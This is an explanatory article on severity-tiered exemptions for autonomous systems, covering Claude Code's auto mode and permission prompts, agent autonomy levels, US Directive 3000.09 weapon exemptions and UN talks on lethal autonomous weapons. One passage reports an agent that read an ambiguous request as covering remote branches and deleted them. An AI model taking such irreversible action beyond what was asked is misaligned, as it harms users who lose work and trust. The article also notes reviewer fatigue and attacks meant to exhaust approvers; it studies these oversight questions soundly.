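# Severity-tiered exemptions for autonomous AI, and whether they lead to wider machine discretion

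## What a severity-tiered exemption is

Claude Code is a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic that reads, writes and runs code on a person's computer. In its "auto mode" it edits files inside the user's project without asking anyone, but a command that would wipe a shared database first goes to a second AI model, which can block it. Anthropic's reason, given in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, is that the user can review an edit afterwards, while some other actions are irreversible.

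A severity-tiered exemption is a rule that frees an autonomous system from a ban, a review, human approval or some other requirement because the harm it could do is below a set level, called the severity threshold. Armies apply such rules to weapons, the European Union applies them to AI products, and AI companies write them for their own models.

### What the rule lifts

A severity-tiered exemption may lift a ban or waive a special review. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone, but only those with a legal or similarly serious effect on a person, so trivial decisions are exempt from the ban. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires three senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three to approve it again before fielding. Weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against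 equipment, such as radar jammers, are exempt from this review.

For Claude Code's file edits, the exemption removes the permission prompt, a request that a person approve an action before it runs. The last kind of duty is only to register or document a system, and it often remains when heavier duties are lifted. The Pentagon's acquisition guidance must still require a written record of why a weapon is exempt from senior review. In the EU, a company that judges its own product "not high-risk" avoids the AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban, but must document that judgment and enter the product in a public register, according to the legal alert *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

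### The parts of the rule

Every severity-tiered exemption needs a measure of severity, a threshold on that measure, someone to sort the cases, and a way to change the threshold later.

Measures of severity vary a lot. US weapons policy uses the target and the kind of force, data protection law uses the effect on a person, and AI companies' safety frameworks use a model's capabilities. For agents, the usual measure is whether anyone can undo the act, often combined with how much damage a mistake would do. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) sorts actions on those two dimensions. All of these measures are proxies for harm and can mislead. For example, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files, notes that a short command to run a Python setup script looks routine, but that approving it lets any code hidden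 in the script run.

For a threshold in numbers, take the scheme that Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, propose for companies that build their own agents. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on up to twelve dimensions, among them reversibility, data sensitivity and "blast radius", meaning how widely a failure would spread. A single 3 puts the agent in the high-risk tier, where controls include outside validation. Only an agent with a 1 on everything counts as low-risk and gets by with things like documentation and logs. The purpose is to stop one serious danger from vanishing into an average: eleven 1s and a 3 for irreversible actions average about 1.17, which sounds harmless. (The scheme also has an average-score test, set at 1.5, to separate medium from low risk. As written it does no work, since no average can reach 1.5 unless some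 score is already 2 or more.)

Someone or something then has to decide which side of the line each case falls on. Under the AI Act, the provider decides for its own product, which is self-classification. In auto mode, an AI model decides. Other tools leave the decision to the user, with mixed results. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants wrote rules in advance for categories of consequence: allow, ask me, or never. Three of the categories contained both actions the task required and actions that overstepped it, so "allow" could let the unwanted ones through and "never" could block the useful ones. A better threshold would not have helped, because the categories were too coarse.

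The line is much harder to move under some rules than others. Amending the AI Act in 2026 required votes in two institutions. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council gave its approval on 29 June. The law firm DLA Piper points out that the Act's risk tiers stayed in place even so. A company can act faster. Anthropic gave a week's notice in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), dated 7 August, before switching new sessions on several subscription plans to auto mode.

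### Machine discretion

Machine discretion is a system's power to choose between courses of action when no person has fixed the answer in advance, and a system can be exempt without having it. Lawyers have long worked with human discretion. *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion* (Covilla, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a local health authority that inspects fruit sellers and, on finding rotten fruit, may close the shop, fine the owner or publicise the case in the local paper. The official has discretion over both what counts as "rotten" and which penalty to impose, because the law specifies neither.

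An agent is in a similar position when a user tells it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a body of code). In a case from Anthropic's incident log, the agent listed the branches on the remote server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The request was ambiguous, and the user may have meant only the local copies, but the agent decided that it covered the remote ones.

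*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) argues that such gaps are unavoidable because the principles in any list will sometimes conflict or fail to decide a case. It also finds that models trained on human judgments develop their own ways of weighing the principles, which can differ a good deal from people's. In public administration, *Artificial Discretion as a Tool of Governance* (Young, Bullock and Lecy) uses the term "artificial discretion" for a similar idea.

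*Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (2023) argues instead that an algorithm is not itself a site of discretion, and that the danger is that automation takes discretion away from the officials whom the public expects to exercise it. The dispute is partly about words. Under the definition above, machine discretion exists whenever software settles an open question, whether or not the software has anything like judgment. The concern about officials losing discretion applies whichever definition is used.

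### In, on and out of the loop

How much a person still does is also a separate matter, usually described in terms that come from discussions of weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a weapon has a human in the loop if it can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. The human is on the loop if the weapon does these things itself under an operator who can override it, and out of the loop if it needs no human input at all. Human Rights Watch also treats a weapon as out of the loop in effect when supervision is very limited. Official US usage of "autonomous weapon system" is broader. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) notes that the term also covers weapons with a supervising operator.

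*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy, defined by the role left to the user.

| User's role | What the user does | What the agent does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Plans and directs the work | Helps when called on |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks, and can take over at any time | Carries out its share |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take over directly | Leads the planning and the work |
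| Approver | Clears blockages and signs off consequential acts | Everything else |
| Observer | Reads the logs and holds an emergency off-switch | Everything |

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to run without user involvement. Others, such as Lassiter and Bent (2026) in *Defining AI Agents*, define it as the ability to operate without external guidance. The first definition is more useful for exemptions because a rule can't easily make a model less able, but it can require the model to stop and ask the user.

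Most exemptions for agents make the user the approver, so the terms "in the loop," "on the loop" and "out of the loop" describe single actions rather than the whole system. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions, such as reading a file, run at once and leave only a log entry, so the user is out of the loop. Medium-risk actions trigger a notice and give the user a short time to cancel, perhaps 30 seconds, so the user is on the loop. High-risk actions wait for explicit approval, so the user is in the loop. The same user can be in all three positions within a minute, depending on how the software rates each action. Feng and colleagues list this rating as an open problem, because it may be hard to tell reliably which actions are consequential.

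### Why regulators use tiers

The basic case for a severity-tiered exemption is proportionality, the idea that the effort put into a safeguard should match the harm it prevents. The US weapons directive, for example, calls for physical and software safeguards "consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement or of tampering. Suppose an act has probability p of going wrong and would then do harm h, and a reviewer catches a share r of the bad cases. If a review takes effort c, measured in the same units as h, it is worth having only if r × p × h is greater than c, which fails when h is small enough.

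c rises when reviewers are scarce. Senior review of a weapon twice takes up the time of some of the most senior people in the Pentagon. At the other end of the scale, users of coding agents can face hundreds of prompts in a session, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* traces 80 of its 290 reports to people who had let the agent act without prompts.

Constant asking also lowers r, because people stop reading. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but this is weak evidence because most prompts probably concern safe commands. For better evidence, the company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At 13.6%, a check that costs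 a dollar of someone's time pays off only where the expected harm is above roughly $7; at 5%, the threshold is $20. Anthropic published these results while arguing for replacing prompts, and the testers had no code of their own at stake, so the true rates for working programmers may well be higher, though these caveats don't explain the decline over a session as easily.

Attackers can also exploit reviewers' inattention. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind researchers anticipate attacks designed to wear reviewers down until they approve anything.

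Fewer prompts do not necessarily bring back careful review. In the experiment with user-written rules, participants who had written rules saw fewer prompts about overreaching actions than the other groups, and approved more of those actions. They had personally approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in their sessions. There is a selection effect, since the prompts covered only actions that participants had earlier marked "ask me", not those they had ruled out. Still, the result suggests that the number of prompts is not the whole problem. The subject of the prompt seems to matter too. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests.

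The attention argument supports asking people about fewer, more serious actions. Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, recommends roughly this approach, with human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and regular audits of whether the oversight works. The argument is weaker as a reason to let the agent do everything else without approval, because a designer could also confine it to a sealed environment or have it refuse certain acts outright, and neither requires asking a person.

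### Two claims about these exemptions

One objection to severity-tiered exemptions is that they concede a principle. Someone who holds that machines must not decide certain matters, but lets them decide the minor ones, seems to be left with only a view about how much machines should decide. The other objection is that later changes widen the exemptions, wherever the line was first drawn.

Either claim could be true without the other. In the fruit-seller example, the city might let software choose between a newspaper notice and a small fine, while only an official may close a shop. The software would then have discretion over a penalty, so if the first claim is right, the city has conceded the principle, even if the rule stays unchanged for fifty years. Alternatively, the city might let the software issue only fines for expired licences, from a fixed table, up to €50, and raise that cap every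 year. The exemption would widen steadily, but the software would never choose anything. Covilla explains that German administrative law draws a similar line, allowing an authority to fully automate a decision only where a statute permits it and no discretion or margin of assessment is involved. The two claims also need different evidence, since the first depends on what accepting a principle commits people to and the second on what happened to actual rules.

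Widening can take four forms, and tightening is the reverse of each.

- Coverage: more users or uses qualify. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview on one subscription plan, and in August 2026 the company made it the default on several. In weapons policy, the 2023 US directive added an exemption for systems that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment, as Breaking Defense reported.
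- Threshold: the rule tolerates worse harm. Anthropic has used a severity scale on which overwriting a scratch file is a 0 and deleting rows from a production database is a 7; an agent free to do only the former would gain a higher threshold if its maker let it do the latter unasked.
- Proof: the same exemption becomes easier to claim, as when a company that once needed an outside test may now fill in its own questionnaire.
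- Visibility: the public record shrinks. The European Commission proposed to stop registering products that providers had judged not high-risk, and *Digital Omnibus on AI* describes how Parliament and Council restored the duty, though with simplified content.

A single change can both widen and narrow machine discretion. As Anthropic extended auto mode to more users, it added a category of actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, that the checking model should never approve.

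## Exempting weapons by target and type of force: the US directive

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the US military's main policy on autonomous weapons, determines which weapons need extra approval from top officials, called senior review, and which can go through the ordinary process for buying arms. It does not ban any weapon. The department issued the directive in November 2012 and replaced it in January 2023, and President Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The 2012 and 2023 versions are both public, so anyone can check whether the exemptions widened or narrowed between them.

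### How the directive sorts a weapon

The 2023 version of the directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions, or munitions that an operator guides by hand, for instance with a laser. Low severity can't be the reason for all of these exclusions, since a mine can kill whoever steps on it with no operator nearby. Exempt weapons skip only senior review, while excluded systems are also not subject to the directive's testing rules or its requirement for human judgment.

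The directive covers the remaining autonomous weapons and also semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may find and track potential targets, rank the selected ones, time its own shot and steer itself to the target, as long as the operator keeps the choice of target. Paragraph 1.2.d then exempts four classes from senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode. They may use lethal force, including against people.
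- Operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. They may select only materiel targets, meaning equipment as opposed to people.
- Operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, again only against materiel targets.
- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force (no projectile or explosion) against materiel targets.

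An "operator-supervised" weapon has a human on the loop, who can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

An autonomous weapon that fits none of these classes, and that no earlier approval covers, goes through senior review twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. At the first review they check, among other things, that the design leaves commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that engagements will stay within the intended time and area, and that the plan for using the weapon accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. At the second they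 check that these things have been demonstrated and that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

The exemptions depend only partly on the severity of the harm. A semi-autonomous weapon is exempt because of who chose the target, however much harm it can do. The two defensive exemptions depend on the kind of target, the purpose, and an operator's supervision. Only the exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force depends on harm alone, and the directive uses the type of force as a proxy for that harm.

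### A jammer, a ship's gun and a drone

A jammer that finds an enemy radar and masks its signal with noise is exempt because it applies non-lethal, non-kinetic force to equipment. It does not need a supervising operator. The direct effect on the radar is slight and may stop when the jamming does, but the consequences can be much larger, for example if bombers fly through the gap or if the radar was also guiding civilian aircraft. The exemption does not depend on these later effects, although the weapon's legal review and the rules of engagement might cover them.

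The treatment changes if the military attacks the same radar by other means. The directive does not cover a program that disables the radar through a cyberattack. A loitering munition, a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it, uses kinetic force, so it needs senior review twice if it selects the radar by itself as part of an offensive. This is odd if the purpose is to measure harm, because all three weapons might put the radar out of action for the same hour.

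A ship's anti-missile gun, such as the US Navy's Phalanx, has seconds to hit an incoming missile. It can be exempt from senior review because the ship has a crew, the attack is urgent, the target is a missile and an operator can stop the gun. The gun would need review if the navy removed the operator's ability to intervene, or if the gun selected people on the deck of an approaching boat. It could still select the boat itself without review, since a boat is equipment and the directive does not require a materiel target to be unoccupied. The exemption therefore allows lethal results, so long as the weapon selects an object and the other conditions hold.

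Finally, a drone that searches an area and chooses which people to attack fits none of the exemptions, so it needs senior review. It would need review even if it fired rubber bullets, because the exemption for non-lethal force covers only force used against equipment.

If an operator marks one person on a screen and the drone then flies to that person and kills them, the drone is semi-autonomous and exempt. The result is just as lethal as if the drone had picked the target, but a human made the choice. The 2023 version of the directive closes one way of stretching this exemption. An operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a general class of targets or a particular model of tank does not count. An operator could not tell a drone to attack "enemy soldiers" in general and then call it semi-autonomous.

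### What exempt weapons still have to pass

Weapons exempt from senior review must still meet most of the directive's requirements. They need realistic testing, verification of their hardware and software, trained operators and a legal review, however the department buys them. The people who use them must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The weapons must also allow appropriate human judgment, though the directive doesn't define "appropriate". Much of what senior reviewers check is therefore required even without their review, but the review adds a check by officials outside the service that wants the weapon.

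That service also decides whether the weapon needs senior approval. The military departments, the special operations command and the defence agencies must submit any weapon that does, so in effect they classify their own weapons, although within a single government department. Under the directive, a service or agency can ask for advice on whether a weapon needs review from a working group that includes members from the policy, testing and legal offices.

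Whether a weapon is exempt depends on how the service intends to use it, which may be much narrower than what the weapon can do. The same gun could defend a ship against missiles or attack people ashore. The directive therefore requires combatant commanders, who run US operations in the field, to get specific approval before using or modifying a weapon in a way that falls outside the exemptions. The rule is sensible, but it depends on commanders checking, in wartime, which paragraph of the directive the weapon was fielded under.

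Because exempt weapons still go through the ordinary process, changing that process can matter more to them than changing the exemptions. A memo by Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth aims to reform the lengthy approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Autonomous weapons of this kind will often qualify for a defensive exemption because they target equipment. Testing could also weaken, since the Pentagon's 2026 budget request cut the proposed budget of its operational testing office by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Both steps leave paragraph 1.2.d unchanged but affect how much scrutiny exempt weapons get in practice.

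### Years without a senior review

According to a 2019 statement, no weapon had yet needed senior review, though the directive was about seven years old. People can interpret this in quite different ways.

On the most critical reading, the exemptions left the rule with little to cover. The services could get what they wanted by building semi-autonomous weapons and defensive guns, and because they classified the weapons themselves, borderline ones could end up exempt. On a more favourable reading, the review was a deterrent. Designers knew that an autonomous weapon for attacking people would need six signatures, so they designed something else. The technology may also not have been ready, leaving the services with nothing to submit.

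Some evidence suggests that reviews did not happen partly because people did not know how to start one. Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had worked on the 2012 directive, told Breaking Defense that it "wasn't necessarily clear what to do" or whom to talk to. In his view, the 2023 version set out how to conduct a review. If he is right, the unclear process may have held back autonomous weapons more than the drafters intended.

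The 2019 statement doesn't show which reading is correct, because it gives the number of reviews but not the number of weapons that might have needed one. To tell, we would need to know how many autonomous weapons the services had developed, how many they had called exempt, and on what grounds. The 2012 directive did not require anyone to record these decisions. The 2023 version does, but it does not require anyone to publish the records, so outsiders still can't calculate how often the services claim an exemption.

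### What changed between 2012 and 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defence of crewed bases and platforms | Covers static defence of bases and onboard defence of platforms | Adds networked defence by weapons located elsewhere | Wider |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels | No exemption | Exempt with operator supervision, against equipment only | Wider |
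| Semi-autonomous weapons | Exempt, with a rule for uncrewed platforms that lose communications | Exempt only without an autonomous mode; the communications rule is gone | Mixed |
| Upgrades to an approved weapon | No specific trigger for a new senior review | New senior review if the weapon differs substantially | Tighter |
| Record of exemptions | None | Written record before formal development and again before fielding | Tighter |
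| Waiver of senior review | For "urgent military operational need", but never for the legal review | For "urgent military need", with no exception for the legal review | Looser on paper |

Networked defence lets one weapon protect something at a distance. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive exempted "onboard defense" of crewed platforms, so a gun on one ship that fired autonomously to protect a second ship did not clearly qualify, but it does under the 2023 version. The change is smaller for bases because the 2012 wording did not expressly require the gun to be on the base it defended.

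The exemption for uncrewed vehicles and vessels goes further. The original defensive exemption was easy to justify because people might die if the gun had to wait for an operator, whereas a gun that defends an uncrewed boat protects equipment. The exemption for uncrewed platforms also omits two conditions that still apply to crewed ones, that the defence is local and that the attack is time-critical or massed. As militaries field more uncrewed vehicles, this exemption will probably cover more weapons, even if its wording stays the same.

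The change for semi-autonomous weapons is harder to judge. The 2012 version required drones to be designed so that they would not start selecting new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operator. The 2023 version drops that sentence, but it also makes any weapon with an autonomous mode ineligible for the semi-autonomous exemption. A drone designed to take over target selection when the link fails would therefore need senior review unless another exemption applied. The directive no longer explicitly requires designs that prevent a drone from doing this by accident, though more general rules on minimising failures still apply.

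The 2023 version is clearly tighter on upgrades. It requires a new review if a weapon's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. This matters for software because an update can greatly change a weapon without changing its hardware. The weak point is that someone has to interpret "substantially". A series of small updates might add up to a large change even if none of them seems to need a review.

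Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the revision, called it "not a major policy change" in remarks reported by Breaking Defense (2023). He described the aim as clearer language, and explained the timing by a department rule that directives must be reissued, updated or cancelled every ten years. Much of the text does clarify language, including the new definition of a target group, but the exemption for uncrewed vehicles goes further. From January 2023, an autonomous gun defending such a vehicle no longer needed senior review, which is widening by coverage.

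### The waiver

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, welcomed the first directive in a 2013 review as effectively a moratorium on lethal ones, but objected that the policy was temporary and that senior officials could waive it. In 2023, however, Horowitz told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". His description fits the wording better, because senior reviewers could approve a weapon if they were satisfied with it. There was a moratorium only for as long as nobody requested approval or the reviewers refused every request.

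Senior officials can also ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review requirements in an urgent case, so a weapon could skip both approvals. In the 2012 version, the waiver could not remove the requirement for a legal review. The 2023 version has no such exception. It also drops the word "operational" from the test of urgent need, so a need might now qualify even if it did not come from a current operation, though how much this changes is debatable.

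The 2023 version of the directive separately requires the services to have lawyers review their autonomous weapons, and the waiver does not cover that requirement. A waiver can, however, remove the senior officials' check that the lawyers have finished.

The stronger objection is that neither version of the directive obliges the department to announce waivers, so the public can't tell how often officials grant them. Congress has since taken an interest, and the Institute for Law & AI lists a provision on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable parts of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

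### The 2026 order to revise the directive

Trump ordered the update in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June. It gave the secretary of war, the administration's title for the defence secretary, 90 days to issue the revised directive and required annual reviews after that. Its stated aims include faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also systems that people can control and that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention senior review or any of the exempt classes, so an update could comply with it whether or not it changed paragraph 1.2.d to exempt more weapons.

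The 90 days ended on 3 September. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new version, or whether any new version changed the exemptions. The 2023 version is still the one to use for comparison, but as of December 2026 it may no longer describe the rules in force.

A classified revision of Directive 3000.09 is also possible, though the memorandum is not evidence of one. In it Trump ordered a classified annex, also within 90 days, to deal with "sensitive national security issues". The annex might contain instructions about autonomous weapons, but it would be part of the memorandum, not a secret edition of the directive. The department released both earlier versions of the directive to the public. Classifying the next one would count as widening even if every exemption stayed the same, because the public could no longer see what the exemptions allow.

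Annual review may matter more than the first deadline. Ten years passed between the directive's first and second versions, whereas a yearly review gives officials far more chances to add an exemption or remove one that has caused trouble.

They could also change which weapons are exempt by redefining terms, without adding or removing an exemption. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions instead of replacing them. The definitions matter because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt whatever harm they do. If "selected by an operator" came to include choosing a type of target from a menu, many weapons that now need senior review would stop needing it.

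A week after the order, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a rapid update (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. According to the Office of Senator Gallego, the letter contained six questions, with answers due by 26 June. In one, he asked how the new directive would prevent autonomous systems from firing on US troops. In another, he asked whether the department had studied the possibility that an enemy would deliberately cause an accident to turn allies against hosting US bases or allowing overflights.

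The second question concerns a kind of harm that paragraph 1.2.d does not account for. If a defensive gun destroyed an ally's empty drone, it would hit only equipment, but the diplomatic damage could be severe.

### The attempt to put the review into law

On 10 June 2026, five days after Trump's order, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence bill that would write the 2023 review process into law. The Pentagon could then no longer change the process by itself, as it can with a directive. Liang describes a framework that would also require human supervision, a means of stopping an engagement, and records of the data and logic behind target selection. A central repository would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

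Near misses matter especially for exempt weapons. These weapons don't go through senior review, so reports from the field may be the first sign that an exemption covers something more dangerous than its drafters expected.

The draft would also prohibit using AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Directive 3000.09 has no comparable ban, since even the weapons it treats most strictly can be approved. Liang notes that the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal for a broader ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons. An AI system could therefore still help choose a nuclear weapon's target, as long as a person made the decision to launch it.

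The bill still urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, and the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary presents a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems as a way to "adopt the future of warfare". Democrats wrote much of the bill's language on human judgment, which the Republican majority accepted into its draft. The committee drew on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and on parts of the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), which Senator Mark Kelly introduced on 4 June.

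Some specialists doubted that codification would be enough. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill does not spell out what human judgment would look like. In the Small Wars Journal (2026), the analyst Tsotniashvili called codification necessary but insufficient, and warned that without ways to hold people accountable, the law might preserve only the appearance of human control.

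The effect on the exemptions would depend largely on how Congress drafted the law. If Congress copied the four classes into law, the Pentagon would need a new statute to add a fifth. If Congress only required the Pentagon to run a review process, officials could exempt more weapons from it. The House version leaves them more room. Liang reports that it instructs the Pentagon to update its own policy, considering many of the same issues but with less detail and more deference.

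Senate Democrats then blocked their chamber's version of the bill in mid-July over objections to the war in Iran, as CBS News reported in *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Lee (2026), in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*, describes a further obstacle: the House had arranged to attach a contested voting bill before sending the measure to the Senate. At that point, only the Senate's draft contained the codified review. It is unclear what has happened since to the review or the nuclear-launch ban.

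## The non-lethal line in international law

The US exemption for non-lethal force covers only attacks on equipment. States at the United Nations have argued over a much broader exemption, which would cover any weapon that cannot kill, even one that selects and injures people. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The official subject is "lethal autonomous weapons systems", and delegations have disagreed for years about how much the word "lethal" should matter.

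### The dispute over "lethal"

If a new treaty covered only lethal weapons, it would apply to a drone that finds and shoots people, but not to one that finds and stuns them or to a turret that sprays a crowd with an irritant. The law of war would still apply to all three in an armed conflict, but any new duties, such as realistic testing or human control over the choice of targets, would apply only to the drone that shoots.

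Panama objected to a narrow reading on 31 August 2026, when the CCW's expert group began its last session. In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Panama's delegate argues that "lethal" has no basis in the law of war, which protects civilians from injury as well as death, and also protects their property. A 1995 CCW protocol supports Panama's argument, since it bans laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, a non-lethal injury.

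South Korea replied that lethality was part of the group's mandate and should have its plain meaning. There is also a practical case for some limit of this kind, because a definition covering everything that selects and engages a target might include jammers and other equipment that few states want to negotiate about.

Earlier drafts had mostly kept the word "lethal" to the title. The provisional definition of November 2024, which the Congressional Research Service (2025) reproduces, required a system to engage a target without human intervention, but not to kill anyone. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's draft from that December, added that a system was not excluded from the definition just because someone could use it only to injure people or damage objects.

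In the final week, South Korea proposed adding "with lethal force" to the main sentence and leaving the clause about injury and damage unchanged. Ireland thought this would upset a compromise. New Zealand was cautious and said such a change would need an express understanding that "lethal" described what the weapon could do, since a particular use might only cause injury.

The adopted text is close to that combination. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the new main sentence, which covers systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Another United Nations transcript shows that, before the group adopted the text, the chair put on record an understanding that the test is what a system is capable of, regardless of its designers' intent or its main function. A gun that can kill therefore stays within the definition even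 if its owner uses it only to destroy drones.

This leaves a smaller exemption than the word "lethal" suggests. Rubber bullets are meant not to kill, but they can, so a turret that fires them should fall under the definition. Weapons that rarely kill are harder to classify. A government could say that its stun drone is not capable of killing, and a critic could point to people who have died after police used stun weapons on them. The definition doesn't specify how likely death must be before a weapon counts as "capable" of causing it. It also doesn't specify what kind of victim to assume, and a weapon that a healthy soldier would survive might kill a child with a heart condition.

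Capability widens the definition in another way. In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, Aurel Sari points out that sensors and software in a military network might count as parts of an autonomous weapon merely because they could contribute to an attack.

The definition also excludes, regardless of harm, systems that engage a specific target or group of targets that military personnel have chosen. The chair's example was a particular formation that personnel had identified, which is very close to the wording of the US directive. Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, because the human's assessment gets older the longer a weapon flies in search of its target.

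None of this is legally binding yet. Turkey recorded its view that the definition is descriptive and the report creates no new obligations. The rest of the report also became weaker during the session. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), states including Russia and the United States insisted on changes to widely supported provisions, and the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

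### What the November conference decided

The experts' text went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide whether the instrument should be binding only after it is drafted.

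*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), written by a supporter of a treaty, describes a draft from about two in the morning that proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already governed these weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so either country could block a stronger text.

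Most parties wanted more. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Human Rights Watch had counted 76 in September, but it used a stricter test, counting states that had expressed support for moving to negotiations, so the two figures don't show that support rose. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward".

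The September definition is therefore available as a starting point for the non-lethal line, and it is open to change. Losing "prohibitions and restrictions" may matter more than any later edit to the definition, because a weapon can meet it fully and still face no ban.

### The Red Cross line by target

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting the law of war, would sort autonomous weapons mainly by what they attack. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (ICRC, 2026) defines them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The definition does not require that the force be potentially lethal.

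The ICRC and the UN want to ban autonomous weapons whose effects the operator cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people, as JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) explains. Under the draft wording in ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ban on targeting people would apply to any weapon that a person sets off by being present, coming near it or touching it, and to any weapon whose target profile (the pattern its sensors look for) represents a person.

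The remaining weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a lawful target because of its use, but the soldiers may have got off by the time the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object.

| A weapon that chooses its own targets | Line by lethality (September definition) | Line by target (ICRC's policy) |
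| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that shoots soldiers | Inside | Ban |
| Drone that can only stun people | Outside | Ban |
| Gun that shoots down missiles | Inside, because it can kill | Legal, with limits |
| Radar jammer that cannot itself kill | Probably outside | Legal, with limits |
| Armed drone that attacks buses carrying troops | Inside | Illegal, because a bus is not military by nature |

The stun drone is where the two approaches differ most. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could target people without a significant risk to the wounded, the surrendering or civilians. It also fears that such weapons will spread to police forces, although human rights law lets police use force only as a last resort. That second concern applies to a stun drone at least as much as to a lethal one, since police would probably find it easier to justify buying.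 (The ICRC has ethical objections too, among them the argument from dignity.)

A rule that draws the line by type of target can forbid the milder act. Under such a rule, an autonomous missile may destroy a tank and kill the four people inside, but an autonomous drone may not stun a soldier standing next to it. This makes little sense if the aim is to minimise deaths in each engagement. The ICRC's case is stronger if the aim is to limit mistakes, because a warship is easier to recognise than a soldier who is trying to surrender.

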